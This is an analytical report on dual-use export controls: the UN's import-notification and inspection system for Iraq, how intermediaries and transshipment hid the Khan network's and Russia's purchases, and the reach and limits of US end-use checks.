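Not every item had two forms, however. Under paragraphs 12 and 13 of the design, Iraq had to report everything on the lists, including items described only in general terms, while supplier governments had to report only items identified specifically. Suppliers therefore didn't have to guess whether an ordinary pump fell under a vague heading, but the UN had only Iraq's report for many goods. The lists for the notification system also differed from those for Iraq's regular half-yearly declarations. UNMOVIC's *Summary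 of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) recommends making the two sets of lists consistent to avoid ambiguity during inspections.

Under paragraph 10, if inspectors found an item that had been imported without notification, there would be a strong presumption that Iraq had bought it for a banned purpose, and the UN could have it destroyed, removed or made harmless. Inspectors who found a fermenter, for example, only had to check the files for a notification. They did not have to prove what Iraq meant to do with it, which is usually the hardest thing to establish about a dual-use item.

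Paragraphs 26 to 29 covered attempts to get around the system:

- If goods might be entering Iraq without any notification, inspectors could search border posts or any other place without warning, and could make Iraq impound a consignment until they had opened it.
- If a country of transshipment learned that the goods' final destination was Iraq, it had to tell the joint unit.
- The same applied to goods in a bonded warehouse, where importers store goods under customs control, if their destination changed to Iraq.
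- If Iraq seemed to be importing more than its civilian industry could use, the UN would tell it to stop and recommend that all states make no new commitments to supply the item.

The last rule would have applied to the kind of stockpiling Iraq had tried in the 1980s. The definition of a supplier was also broad. It included anyone involved in a deal who learned that the goods were going to Iraq, so it could cover a broker or freight company as well as the manufacturer.

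The rules on transit and warehouses worked only if someone knew where the goods were going, so a customs officer who read a false manifest had nothing to report. The system's designers seem to have understood this, because they wrote that it had to be backed by unrestricted inspections throughout Iraq. Rolf Ekéus, who headed UNSCOM, wrote in an annex to the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 7 December 1995* (1995) that inspectors would look for goods at declared sites and anywhere else they had reason to expect undeclared goods. They might also station staff at border crossings.

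### How much did governments report?

Iraq had to start sending notifications by 26 May 1996, and supplier governments had to start on 1 October. UNSCOM had first asked members of the Security Council and the main former suppliers whether they would be ready, and told them it would go ahead unless enough of them objected in writing. Only one government objected, but the others' silence doesn't show that they had working procedures.

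UNSCOM rarely published figures for notifications. UNSCOM (1998) reports about 50 transactions in the roughly six-month reporting period before April 1998, or two a week. Most of the goods came in under the programme that let Iraq trade oil for humanitarian supplies. UNSCOM's accounts of the system in October 1996, April 1998 and April 1999 do not include a running total or the number of governments that took part, so we cannot calculate how often the two sides' reports matched. The OPCW now calculates this rate for chemicals.

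Even this small flow of trade was hard to handle. After 18 months, UNSCOM reported that it would need significantly more resources to carry out the procedures in full, and warned of serious consequences once sanctions eased and trade grew. The joint unit had started out short of office space because UNSCOM's staff had tripled since 1991 while its New York offices had not expanded. Supplier governments generally cooperated, but some still did not understand which items they had to report.

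### What inspectors found from 1993 to 1998

Before the system started, Iraq had already bought missile parts despite sanctions and the presence of inspectors in the country. Between 1993 and 1995, a foreigner under contract to Iraqi missile establishments visited three countries looking for guidance and control parts. In one of them, the buyer found suppliers, set up an office and shipped parts to another country through a chain of companies. Authorities there intercepted one shipment on its way to Iraq. Iraq then handed over parts it had received in earlier shipments.

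From 1996 to 1998, UNMOVIC found no evidence that Iraq had tried to use any declared import for a banned programme. But inspectors found several cases in which Iraqi facilities had obtained listed dual-use goods without a notification. Iraq replied that the facilities had bought them from private traders on the "local market". Somebody had still brought the goods into the country, and Iraq was supposed to report listed imports. UNMOVIC came to see these purchases as the start of a pattern in which private businesses took over buying that state agencies had previously done.

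Inspectors noticed these purchases because they visited the facilities, a method that could work even where neither side had sent a form.

UNSCOM found other undeclared items, although its reports do not always separate new imports from those that had been in Iraq for years. In 1996 it found dual-use chemicals, equipment and a biological laboratory unit. In the last three months of 1998 it found valves, storage vessels, filter presses, a fermenter control unit and more growth media. The chemical teams detected no banned activity in that period. UNSCOM does not seem to have applied the presumption of guilt in paragraph 10 very strictly. In the chemical cases of 1996, it discussed each find with the Iraqi authorities, who then dealt with it.

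Inspectors could follow equipment they had already recorded, as they did with three industrial chillers. In 1996 UNSCOM was overseeing the destruction of Al-Hakam, Iraq's main biological weapons plant, and agreed to spare the chillers because Iraq wanted them for hospitals. Inspectors tagged them. Iraq then moved one without giving the required 30 days' notice and, when UNSCOM asked about it, said it was going to a production line in an industrial plant. UNSCOM put a camera on it. In September, Iraq asked for permission to send all three to hospitals after all. Paperwork alone would have given no reason to suspect a chiller meant for a hospital.

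### After the inspectors left

UNSCOM withdrew its staff on 16 December 1998, just before the United States and Britain began bombing Iraq, and UN weapons inspectors did not return until November 2002. Iraq stopped sending notifications when the inspectors left. Supplier governments continued to send theirs, but the UN could not compare them with Iraq's account or check them through inspections in Iraq.

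Iraq had nevertheless kept preparing notifications without sending them, and in 2002 it gave them to UNMOVIC along with its overdue half-yearly declarations. The declarations listed most of the dual-use chemical and biological goods it had bought without UN authorisation, such as DNA sequencers and corrosion-resistant chemical equipment. UNMOVIC found that Iraq had used this equipment for legitimate purposes.

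Iraq had been developing the Al Samoud missile, with a declared range of 149 kilometres, one kilometre below the limit. The missile used parts from the Soviet SA-2 anti-aircraft missile, which Iraq called the Volga. UNSCOM objected because such parts could also go into longer-range weapons. Inspectors had begun tagging the Volga missiles in 1996 so that Iraq could not secretly convert them.

While the inspectors were away, Iraq imported at least 380 SA-2 engines. A state trading company under its military industry authority obtained them with the help of a private Iraqi company and a foreign one. The engines were for a later version of the missile, Al Samoud-2, which UNMOVIC ruled in February 2003 was banned. The state company also arranged contracts for gyroscopes, accelerometers and test equipment for guidance systems. The tags covered only the missiles Iraq already had, so they could not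 stop it from using new engines in workshops that nobody was inspecting.

UNMOVIC worked this out from Iraq's declarations, interviews and inspections after inspectors returned to the country. Early in 2003, a team searching computers at an Iraqi facility found files on the trading companies and the foreign network that had supplied missile parts.

In May 2002 the Council had also changed the rules for legal trade by drawing up a Goods Review List. UN staff could quickly approve contracts for anything neither on the list nor banned outright, while contracts for listed goods went to the sanctions committee. After the 2003 invasion, the Council ended the list along with most trade sanctions, though Resolution 1051 formally stayed in force.

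### Did Iraq need to face all three controls?

UNMOVIC concluded that monitoring required a combination of effective export controls in every potential supplier country, notifications of exports and imports, and on-site inspections. UNSCOM (1994) had similarly argued, two years before the first notification arrived, that no single part of the monitoring system would be enough. UNMOVIC was also judging a system that it and its predecessor had run, so its conclusion should be checked against the record.

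| Period | Export restrictions | Advance notifications | UN inspectors for these weapons | What Iraq obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s to 1984 | No international controls on these dual-use goods | None | None | Plants, equipment and precursors, bought openly |
| 1985 to 1990 | Licensing in some supplier countries | None | None | Precursors through brokers, but no fermenters for a dedicated weapons plant |
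| 1991 to 1995 | UN sanctions | None | Present | Missile guidance parts, until one shipment was stopped |
| 1996 to 1998 | UN sanctions | Iraq and suppliers | Present, with interruptions | Undeclared goods from local traders; no known misuse of declared ones |
| 1999 to 2002 | UN sanctions | Suppliers only | Absent | At least 380 missile engines; guidance equipment |

The last two rows give the best evidence that inspections helped. After the inspectors left, Iraq's missile purchases grew even though sanctions and supplier notifications continued. But Iraq also had more oil money by then, and its private traders had more experience. The UN may also have known less about earlier purchases than about those it investigated in 2002 and 2003.

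UNMOVIC goes further and credits monitoring with deterring Iraq. According to its summary, Iraq halted some secret missile projects of 1992 and 1993 once the monitoring system was fully working, and resumed banned missile work only after 1998. The guidance parts Iraq bought between 1993 and 1995 suggest a more limited effect, in which monitoring may have kept Iraq from building the missiles but did not stop it from buying parts for them.

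There is also fairly good evidence that export controls hindered Iraq's buying. They caused shortages in the late 1980s, before the UN had any inspectors for these weapons in Iraq. A foreign government also stopped the shipment of guidance parts. The controls mostly made buying slower and more expensive, since Iraq could find other suppliers.

The case for paired notifications is weaker. UNMOVIC's accounts of procurement describe no instance in which a mismatch between an Iraqi form and a supplier's form exposed a secret purchase. The forms probably still helped inspectors decide where to look, check Iraq's half-yearly declarations and interpret what they found. A fermenter in a storeroom, for example, is suspicious only if there is a reliable list of the fermenters that should be in the country.

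The table also has no row for the most important case, unrestricted trade. The UN designed the system for a time when Iraq could trade freely, but Iraq never could while inspectors were there. From 1996 to 1998, sanctions kept legal imports low and a committee approved each dual-use deal. The good record for declared imports therefore cannot show how the system would have handled thousands of ordinary transactions.

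After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group (ISG), an American-led team, searched the country for banned weapons and records of how Iraq had bought its supplies. ISG's *Suspected WMD-Related Dual-Use Goods and Procurement Transactions* lists contracts, offers and attempted purchases involving companies in more than a dozen countries. It reports, for example, that laboratory equipment and chemical precursors entered overland through Syria and Jordan with false cargo manifests, and that bribes kept customs officers from inspecting them. In a separate annex on conventional arms, ISG concluded that some governments, including permanent members of the Security Council, had failed to enforce the sanctions.

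If so, UNMOVIC's requirement that all supplier countries have effective controls was the hardest of the three to meet, because the UN could send inspectors to any building in Iraq but could not make another government investigate its own exporters.

Many entries on ISG's lists describe only an offer or a request for a price, with no proof of delivery. All but one of the suspected dual-use deals date from 1999 or later, when inspectors were mostly absent, so they are little evidence of how well the full system worked. ISG also could not determine whether the dual-use deals had broken sanctions, because it lacked full technical details and did not know whether the UN had approved them. This is a good argument for keeping notifications, since investigators who find a contract for a sterilising machine need a record of permitted sales to tell whether the deal broke sanctions.

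### The price of looking anywhere

According to the 1995 design, no other import or export control came with comparable inspection rights. Under an agreement of May 1991, inspectors could go anywhere in Iraq without notice, copy any record, interview people and take samples abroad for analysis. They also had helicopters and a high-altitude surveillance plane. Inspectors under the Additional Protocol have far less freedom. Iraq had accepted the UN's terms after losing a war, under binding Security Council resolutions and severe sanctions.

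The system was also expensive, given that it monitored only one country. By October 1996 UNSCOM had spent close to $120 million in cash, and governments had lent it aircraft, equipment and staff that it valued at about twice that amount. In 1998 it had more than 60 people in its New York office and up to 100 in Baghdad. Only some of them worked on imports, but those who did relied on the others' knowledge of Iraqi industry.

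Even these powers depended on Iraq's cooperation. In late October 1997 Iraq announced it would no longer accept American inspectors, and it blocked inspections for about three weeks. During that time Iraqi staff moved dual-use equipment out of sight of UNSCOM's cameras. When UNSCOM asked for information about the equipment, Iraq said this was unnecessary. Inspectors later found no direct evidence that Iraq had used it for banned purposes, but they had to carry out several extra inspections to try to find out what had happened.

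A government might accept some of these checks voluntarily if it gained better access to technology in return. Before the vote on Resolution 1051, Italy's ambassador told the UN Security Council that the system would eventually serve Iraq's interests, because other states and companies would be more willing to trade with it. His prediction was never tested, because most sanctions remained until the government that had agreed to the inspections was no longer in power.

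## How do intermediaries and offshore contracts keep a transfer out of the records?

UN inspectors traced many of the purchases Iraq made through brokers because they could work backwards from goods they found in Iraqi buildings. A government tracking its own exports usually can't do that. It has only its customs entries and whatever paperwork the exporter collected from the buyer, so it has to guess what happened to the goods next.

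Intermediaries make it harder to tell who an item's real user is. They are brokers, resellers, freight handlers and other companies that stand between the maker and that user. An intermediary may also sign an offshore contract, which is a purchase or lease signed in a jurisdiction other than the maker's or the real user's. Neither practice is suspicious in itself. A multinational company, for example, may buy for all its factories through an office in one country and pay from a bank account in another.

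### One sale, five governments

Suppose a factory in country A makes vacuum pumps that can be used for both food packaging and uranium enrichment. A trading company in B signs a contract for ten of them, and an affiliate in C pays. The delivery address is a distributor's warehouse in D. The real user is a research institute in E, and A does not allow sales of these pumps to E. D and E belong to a customs union, so lorries cross the border between them without a customs check.

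| Country | Its part in the sale | What its government records |
|---|---|---|
| A | The factory makes the pumps | An export of ten pumps to D, with the company in B as purchaser |
| B | The trading company signs the contract | The company's profit, in its tax return; no customs entry, because the pumps never enter B |
| C | The affiliate pays the factory | At most, a bank transfer abroad for industrial equipment |
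| D | The distributor takes delivery | An import of ten pumps from A |
| E | The institute uses the pumps | Nothing, because the lorry from D crosses an open border |

Everything in the right-hand column is true. A mirror comparison would also show no discrepancy, because A's exports of pumps to D exactly match D's imports from A. But no government has a record of the transfer from D to E, the only one A's government wanted to prevent.

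Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan share such a border with Russia through the Eurasian Economic Union, as The Caspian Post's *The Central Asian Corridor Powering Russia's Wartime Trade* points out. Without the customs union, D would probably record an export to E, but A's government would not routinely see that record. E might also keep its own figures secret. Russia has stopped publishing its customs data, according to KSE Institute (2026), a research group at the Kyiv School of Economics.

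A transfer that involves more governments is not necessarily checked more closely, since B's tax officials check only whether the trading company declared its profit. The factory's sales office may be the only place where someone can see the purchaser, the payer and the delivery address together. In *Sanctions Circumvention*, a set of training slides for companies, Shkurenko (2026) tells sales staff to look out for payments from an unexplained third party and for freight forwarders named as the final destination. Many honest customers' orders also show these signs, and the factory loses money if it turns those customers away.

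### Four ways the pumps could reach the institute

The distributor in D may have lied, for example by signing an end-user certificate for a packaging plant that never ordered any pumps. Officials can catch a false declaration by visiting the plant before shipment, and the manufacturer can by checking its customer. Shkurenko describes the conviction of an Estonian company, Marine Technics Baltia, which sent gas generators and propulsion systems to Russian military users under false certificates for Turkey.

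Orders that name a false end user sometimes contain evidence of the real one. Between 2018 and 2022, the American network equipment company Extreme Networks approved nine orders that named the wrong Russian firm as end user. Several of them included an email or office address of the real buyer, a missile manufacturer, according to Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026). In October 2026, the company agreed to pay the US Treasury and Justice departments about $2 million in total.

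But the distributor may have signed honestly, meaning to sell the pumps to packaging plants in D, and then accepted a better offer from the institute eight months later. In that case, a visit before shipment would have found nothing wrong. A's government needs either a rule that still applies to the pumps after the first sale, such as the American licence requirement for re-exports, or another visit to the warehouse later.

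Since March 2024, Article 12g of the European Union's main Russia regulation has required exporters of certain sensitive goods to ban re-export to Russia in their sales contracts. The European Commission's *"No re-export to Russia" clause* (2024) describes this as a legal version of what many careful exporters already did, and predicts that it will deter buyers outside the EU. But the clause binds only the buyer that signed it, and if that buyer breaks it, the seller has to find out and then act against its own customer.

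In April 2026 the EU introduced a similar clause for sales of oil tankers. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* (2026) explains that a seller who checked the buyer and acted in good faith should not be liable if the buyer later breaks the promise. This is fair to the seller, but it leaves responsibility with the buyer, a foreign company that European courts may struggle to reach.

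There may also have been nothing to declare. The pumps could fall just below the threshold on A's control list, or D could have no law on re-exports. More inspections would not help much, because an inspector who found the pumps in E would not have found a violation. The law has to change, which means A's government must add the pumps to its list, use a catch-all control or persuade D to adopt its own controls.

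Catch-all controls are also weak here because they usually depend on what the exporter knows. The campaign group B4Ukraine argues in *EU Technology Trade Sanctions on Russia* that many European exporters could have avoided triggering these controls even though their Russian customers' military business was public knowledge. It wants the EU to require a licence at a lower level of knowledge.

Finally, the institute could own a company in D that buys the pumps and runs them there. An end-use check would find nothing wrong, because the purchaser exists, the certificate is accurate and the pumps are where they should be. Only the company's ownership connects the pumps to E. Governments therefore need rules that apply to a buyer's owners, and suppliers need to find out who those owners are. Under one such rule, the US Treasury treats a company as sanctioned if sanctioned companies own at least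 half of it. The rule applied to the missile manufacturer in the Extreme Networks case, which had a sanctioned majority owner but was not itself on the sanctions list until 2022.

Sellers also have foreign subsidiaries, and EU companies must make sure that theirs take steps to keep the most sensitive goods from reaching Russia, according to the European Commission's *Making sanctions effective*. Some licensing rules go further and cover goods that any foreign factory makes with controlled software, technology or parts. *To Comply or Not to Comply*, a study of companies in neutral countries, predicts that subsidiaries of Western multinationals will follow these rules but makes a less certain prediction about local firms, which may have less to lose.

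### Centrifuge parts for Libya

Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment laboratory, built a network of middlemen to buy equipment for Pakistan and later used the network to supply other countries. Libya ordered a complete plant with 10,000 gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed to separate its isotopes. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* estimates that the plant needed about a million parts.

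The Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004) reconstructs how some of the parts travelled. The Singapore subsidiary of a German company supplied about 300 tonnes of aluminium bars and tubes, which were not controlled. Scomi Precision Engineering, a factory in Malaysia with about 30 permanent staff, machined the metal into 14 types of parts. Between December 2002 and August 2003, the factory sent the parts to a trading company in Dubai in four shipments.

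According to the police, a Dubai-based businessman who worked with Khan had placed the order, and the factory's managers believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. A consultant the businessman had recommended took back the drawings after each part was finished, supposedly to protect trade secrets.

The police found delivery notes and packing lists for Dubai but none for Libya. The factory's records were therefore accurate except about the purpose of the goods, which its managers did not know. According to OODA Loop's *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation*, someone in Dubai relabelled the cargo as used machinery and loaded it onto the BBC China, a German-owned ship. On 4 October 2003, officials at the Italian port of Taranto took five containers off the ship.

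Trade records played little part in this success. The CIA had penetrated the factory, and satellites followed the shipment from Malaysia. Malaysian nuclear experts who saw police photographs of the parts could not confirm that they were for a centrifuge, because other industries use similar ones. A customs officer inspecting the crates would probably not have recognised them either. The businessman also told the police that other equipment for Libya's programme was on the same ship and was not seized, and that another consignment reached Libya through Dubai two weeks later. If his account is right, even good intelligence about one supplier did not stop deliveries from others.

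Dawn's *Khan network supplied N-parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia* quotes Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, as saying that the Khan network's parts could be designed, made, shipped, assembled and used in five different countries.

The Malaysian police concluded that the factory had broken no law. Malaysia had not signed an Additional Protocol, and its atomic energy act did not cover such parts. The police argued that the protocol would not have applied anyway, because the parts were basic components and not complete centrifuges. That argument is doubtful, because the protocol's equipment list includes housings and molecular pumps specially designed for centrifuges, and the containers held 2,208 casings and 2,208 molecular pumps.

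Still, a report under the protocol would have come too late and named the wrong destination. The last shipment left in August, so Malaysia would have had until the end of November, eight weeks after the seizure, to report it, and the report would have listed Dubai as the destination.

In 2010 Malaysia passed the Strategic Trade Act, which covers brokers and requires permits to export strategic goods or move them through the country. The government has since used the act for AI chips. If the law had existed when the parts were shipped, Malaysian officials could have stopped them without waiting for Italy. But the officials would still have needed a warning, because a manager who thought a casing was for an oil pump would not have applied for a permit to export nuclear parts.

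### Western electronics for Russia

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and others banned exports of many goods that Russia could use in the war. They agreed on a common high-priority list of the 50 types of goods that matter most for Russian weapons, from computer chips to machine tools. Each type has a customs code, so researchers can follow the trade in official statistics.

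Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, found that the value of Russia's imports of these goods had fallen by more than half, although its arms industry needed more of them. Direct sales from the sanctioning countries practically disappeared, while China's share rose from 25–30 per cent before the war to about 75 per cent.

Shkurenko estimates that about 67 per cent of Russia's imports of high-priority goods come from producers outside the sanctioning countries, so most of the remaining trade is not smuggling in the usual sense. Another 16 per cent are goods made in a sanctioning country that intermediaries elsewhere sell on to Russia, and 13 per cent come from factories that Western companies run abroad. In 2023 the three shares were 55, 21 and 18 per cent, so Western companies' products appear to have fallen from 39 to 29 per cent of the total. In the slides,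 Shkurenko gives no period for the newer figures and acknowledges that public trade data cannot separate Chinese products from Western ones resold through China.

These shares measure import value, which may be a poor guide to what matters on the battlefield. American companies account for about 68 per cent of the roughly 5,800 foreign components that Ukrainian military intelligence has identified in Russian weapons. A cheap American chip used in a missile adds little to an import total that includes many Chinese power converters. Risinger and Hilgenstock note that sales of processors and some other chips from Hong Kong have replaced those from the sanctioning countries, but they suspect that many of these chips are still Western.

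Other researchers have found much more rerouting. *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) uses Russian customs records up to the end of 2023, which give both the country that shipped each consignment and the country that made the goods. It compares sanctioned imports with unsanctioned ones before and after the invasion. Imports of sanctioned products from countries friendly to Russia rose by well over 100 per cent, and almost all of the increase was in goods that those countries had not made. About two-thirds of it came originally from countries that had imposed sanctions.

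*EU's Export Embargoes on Russia* (Ito, 2026) uses UN trade data from 2019 to 2024 and finds only limited evidence of such roundabout trade. China, India and Turkey sold Russia more of the banned types of goods, but they did not clearly buy more of them from the EU, except for China's purchases of high-priority goods. Economists, including CEPII (2025), call this switch between suppliers trade diversion, which is different from diversion in the export control sense. Scheckenhofer et al. (2025) compare friendly and neutral countries instead, and conclude that there is strong evidence of evasion. Friendly countries became 20 percentage points more likely to export military goods to Russia.

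Part of the disagreement comes from differences in coverage. Egorov and colleagues studied about 6,000 product codes up to 2023, while the KSE figures cover 50 types of goods and extend later, when Chinese factories had had more time to replace Western ones. The customs records also contain information that UN data lack. Russian importers have reasons to hide a Western origin, so the records are more likely to understate rerouting than to overstate it.

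Diversion is also easier to detect in trade statistics when it passes through a small country. Suppose that Turkey normally imports $1 billion of some component from Europe a year and Kyrgyzstan imports $2 million. If Russian buyers obtain $20 million through Turkey, Turkish imports rise by 2 per cent, which is too little to stand out. The same trade through Kyrgyzstan would multiply its imports by eleven. But most diversion may not pass through small countries.

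In the first ten months of 2025, EU exports of high-priority goods to Kyrgyzstan were nearly 800 per cent above the level before the invasion, according to the campaign group Freedom for Eurasia, and Kyrgyz exports of the same goods to Russia were up about 1,200 per cent. In April 2026 the EU banned exports of certain machine tools and communications equipment to Kyrgyzstan. Interfax's *EU activates anti-circumvention tool for first time* (2026) lists the two product codes. The EU also continued to put individual foreign companies on its sanctions lists, but a trader can replace a listed company with a new one fairly easily. A ban on a whole country applies whoever the buyer is.

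A ban like this may also put pressure on transit countries' governments. Ukraine's sanctions envoy said that the mechanism was working and that it encouraged these governments to tighten their controls on exports and payments, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine urges EU to stop re-export schemes used to circumvent sanctions*. OSW's *A game of cat and mouse* similarly observes that governments outside the sanctions coalition typically acted against suspicious trade only when others pressed them to. Two months earlier, an opinion piece in The Brussels Times, *While Russia creates a humanitarian catastrophe in Kyiv* (2026), had complained that the EU was choosing an easy target and that China, Turkey and Hong Kong mattered more. A German Foreign Ministry report supports part of this complaint. According to Kun.uz's *EU reports success in blocking military-use exports to Russia via Uzbekistan*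 (2025), the report found that trade through several third countries had fallen and that about 80 per cent of attempted evasion was now traced to China and Hong Kong.

Ito estimates that EU sanctions reduced exports of high-priority goods to Russia by 93 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for all sanctioned goods. This estimate does not show how much the high-priority list or the contract clauses contributed. The EU both banned the listed goods and asked companies to watch them closely, so the effect of the list cannot be separated from that of the ban. The estimate also covers only direct exports, whereas the list is meant to help stop indirect ones.

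No published study seems to have isolated the effect of the no-re-export clause. The customs records that Egorov and colleagues used end before the clause came into force, and the EU has since changed several other rules. The fall in the share of transshipped goods since 2023 is consistent with the clause working, but China's growing production would also have lowered that share.

### Chinese minerals for American buyers

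The United States has also been the target of export controls. In December 2024, China banned exports to the United States of antimony, gallium and germanium, metals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. Chinese companies with a licence could still sell them to other countries.

Between December and April, American companies imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico, more than in nearly the previous three years combined, according to BNN Bloomberg's *How U.S. buyers of critical minerals bypass China's export ban* (2025). Neither country mines much antimony and each has only one smelter, but both had joined the top three buyers of Chinese antimony. A Thai subsidiary of a Chinese producer shipped at least 3,366 tonnes of antimony products to the United States from December to May, about 27 times as much as a year earlier.

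The shipping records do not list the raw material's origin, so they do not prove that any particular company transshipped it. Together, though, the figures leave little doubt about the general pattern of transshipment, and two American executives confirmed that they had obtained restricted minerals from China.

This case was easier to see than the Russian one because the US government publishes its import figures and has no reason to hide them, since American law does not forbid the purchases. Chinese officials could see in US statistics that the metal was arriving, but they could not ask American customs officers to stop it, so they could act only against the sellers. In May 2025 China launched a campaign against smuggling and transshipment. Chinese law applies to Chinese companies even when a deal takes place abroad, and serious cases carry prison terms of more than five years.

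The ban made the three minerals harder to buy but did not stop the trade. One American trader was importing about 200 kilograms of gallium a month and wanted to import 500, but feared that larger shipments would attract attention. US imports of the three minerals were on course to match or exceed their pre-ban level, though at higher prices.

The ban caused only part of the price increase, because antimony had already doubled to $22,000 a tonne when China announced its earlier licensing controls, as CSIS's *China's Antimony Export Restrictions* shows. China suspended the ban in November 2025 as part of a trade truce. The suspension now runs until 27 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). The general licensing rules remain, as does a separate ban on sales to American military users, according to a German Marshall Fund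 analyst cited in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

### Does enforcement stop trade or make it more expensive?

Skeptics of export controls can cite the antimony figures and Ito's finding that by 2023 other countries' sales to Russia had almost fully replaced lost EU exports of sanctioned goods, at least in value. In their view, controls mainly reroute trade and give intermediaries a profit.

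The best evidence that sanctioned goods did not all simply reach Russia by another route comes from inside the country. Egorov and colleagues found that imports of sanctioned products from the countries that had banned them fell by 55 per cent relative to other imports. Imports of those products from all countries fell by 27 per cent, so new routes and suppliers replaced only about half of what Russia had lost. Companies that had depended on the sanctioned imports then lost 14 per cent of their revenue, and those in science and technology lost about 20 per cent. These losses should not have occurred if the goods had simply been rerouted. The companies also won fewer government contracts, so the Russian state does not seem to have compensated them.

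Total figures can hide this effect. In the raw data, Russian imports of sanctioned products recovered a good deal by 2023, partly because the war itself increased demand for them. To estimate how much Russia would have imported without sanctions, Egorov and colleagues compare sanctioned products with similar ones that remained legal. Ito's yearly totals for the lost and replacement trade do not include such a comparison.

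The evidence that controls raise prices is mixed. Risinger and Hilgenstock calculate that in 2025 Russia paid China about four times what China's other customers paid for high-priority goods, a premium of about 300 per cent. Controls may not explain all of that premium, because Russia was already paying one in 2021 and may order more expensive models. When Risinger and Hilgenstock compare what Russia pays all its suppliers with the world price, the premium is below 50 per cent for most of the war, and it seems to have declined recently.

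Egorov and colleagues found no relative increase in the price per kilogram of sanctioned products up to 2023, possibly because Russian companies switched to cheaper and worse versions. If so, the sanctions would still have done damage, by lowering the quality of Russian products rather than raising the price of imports.

Machine tools are the only category of high-priority goods in which Russia has increased its imports since 2022, and the premium it pays China for them reached about 300 per cent. Russian factories apparently needed the machines enough to pay that much. But the tracker measures trade mainly in dollars, so much of the increase may come from higher prices, and Russia could be spending more on fewer machines.

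The Russian government's own figures are also hard to interpret. Imports that enter Russia without the trademark owner's consent, which Russian law permits for listed goods, fell by 45 per cent to $20.9 billion in the first eleven months of 2025, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's parallel imports of Western goods fall nearly 50% in 2025* (2026). Tighter enforcement abroad may have contributed to the fall, but so may the government's removal of Western cosmetics and perfumes from the list.

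Whether a control reduces trade probably depends most on how easily the buyer can find another producer and how much transit countries cooperate. China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, so American buyers had little choice but to find a way around the ban. Russia bought Chinese power converters openly. In both cases the buyer's government wanted the goods to arrive, and the transit countries had little reason of their own to stop them.

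Even a large fall in trade may not matter much to a weapons programme that needs only a few parts. In November 2026 a Russian citizen, Alexander Suvorov, pleaded guilty in the United States to sending American electronics to Russia through front companies in Hong Kong. According to UA.News' *A Russian national in the U.S. pleaded guilty to illegally exporting electronics*, the goods included amplifiers suitable for military radar, and the network paid American firms just $72,000 in about a year. Trade statistics would not have revealed purchases that small, but one of the American companies became suspicious and told the authorities.

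## What can an end-use check establish?

Customs figures can show that a country has suddenly started importing more servers, but somebody has to visit a particular buyer to find out whether it still has the ones it ordered. BIS makes a few of its end-use checks before shipment, mainly to establish that the buyer is genuine, but it makes most of them afterwards.

### From a shipping record to a site visit

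The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement of Russia and Belarus Export Controls* (2026) describes how the bureau (BIS) conducts end-use checks. BIS specialists choose the sites by searching shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports for risky goods, buyers and destinations, and a supervisor approves the choice. BIS then tells the foreign government, the company or both that a visit is coming. An export control officer stationed at an American embassy or consulate usually makes the visit. Two special agents based in the United States travel to countries outside the officers' areas.

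Before the visit, the specialists try to get the licence, the shipping papers and a picture or technical description of the goods from the exporter. The officer can then compare these with what is on the site, take photographs and collect documents.

How much the officer sees depends on whether the owner lets the officer in and whether the host government lets the officer work there. UN inspectors in Iraq could enter any building without notice, but an American official in Malaysia or China has no power to search a warehouse. BIS told the auditors that the number of checks it can do depends partly on its officers' access.

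A check ends with one of three ratings. "Favorable" means the buyer is complying with the licence and the rules. "Unfavorable" means there are signs of a violation, such as goods having gone to another user. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the buyer refused to cooperate, the officer could not find the business, or nobody could say what had happened to the goods.

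An unverified result doesn't prove diversion, but BIS specialists are supposed to put the parties on an internal watch list so that licensing staff examine later applications more closely. The specialists can also nominate the parties for the Unverified List, which names foreign parties whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm. After an unfavourable result, they must also open a lead for investigators. The most serious step is adding a party to the Entity List. Export Compliance Daily reported on a BIS rule that added 26 companies and people to that list, some of them for evading end-use checks.

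These penalties work only if officials apply them. The auditors looked at all 94 unverified checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. In 15 cases, specialists had not put the parties on the watch list, and in another they took 706 days to do so. Only eight of the checks led to an entry on the Unverified List. In one case, the supposed recipient in Hong Kong had no premises there and ignored BIS's request. The officer recommended listing the company, but nobody nominated it.

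### How many checks are there?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year ending September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 took place before shipment. The other 1,786 could uncover a diversion only after the goods had left the United States. BIS handled about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025, or roughly 560 for each pre-shipment check.

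Officers stationed abroad carried out about 88 per cent of the checks. In the fiscal years 2022 and 2023, BIS had 11 such officers and one analyst, in ten locations. It recorded 2,988 checks over those two years. If those 12 people had done all of them, each would have made about 125 a year, or one every two working days, including time for travel and reports. Congress has since provided money to hire more officers.

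Coverage of China is much lower than the total suggests. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counts 174 post-shipment checks for China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2024, against about 1.79 million exports, or about one check per 10,000 exports.

Even this figure is slightly too high, because it counts approved checks, including some that never happened. Of the 642 checks BIS approved for China and Hong Kong from 2020 to 2024, 99 were still open in its records months or years later, a backlog its managers learned of from the auditors. Officers had never carried out 23 of these checks, which concerned goods worth about $1.75 million. Specialists had failed to close the other 76 on time, and half of those had been open for more than a year. Because of the delays, Chinese parties in 13 unsatisfactory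 checks were missing from the watch list.

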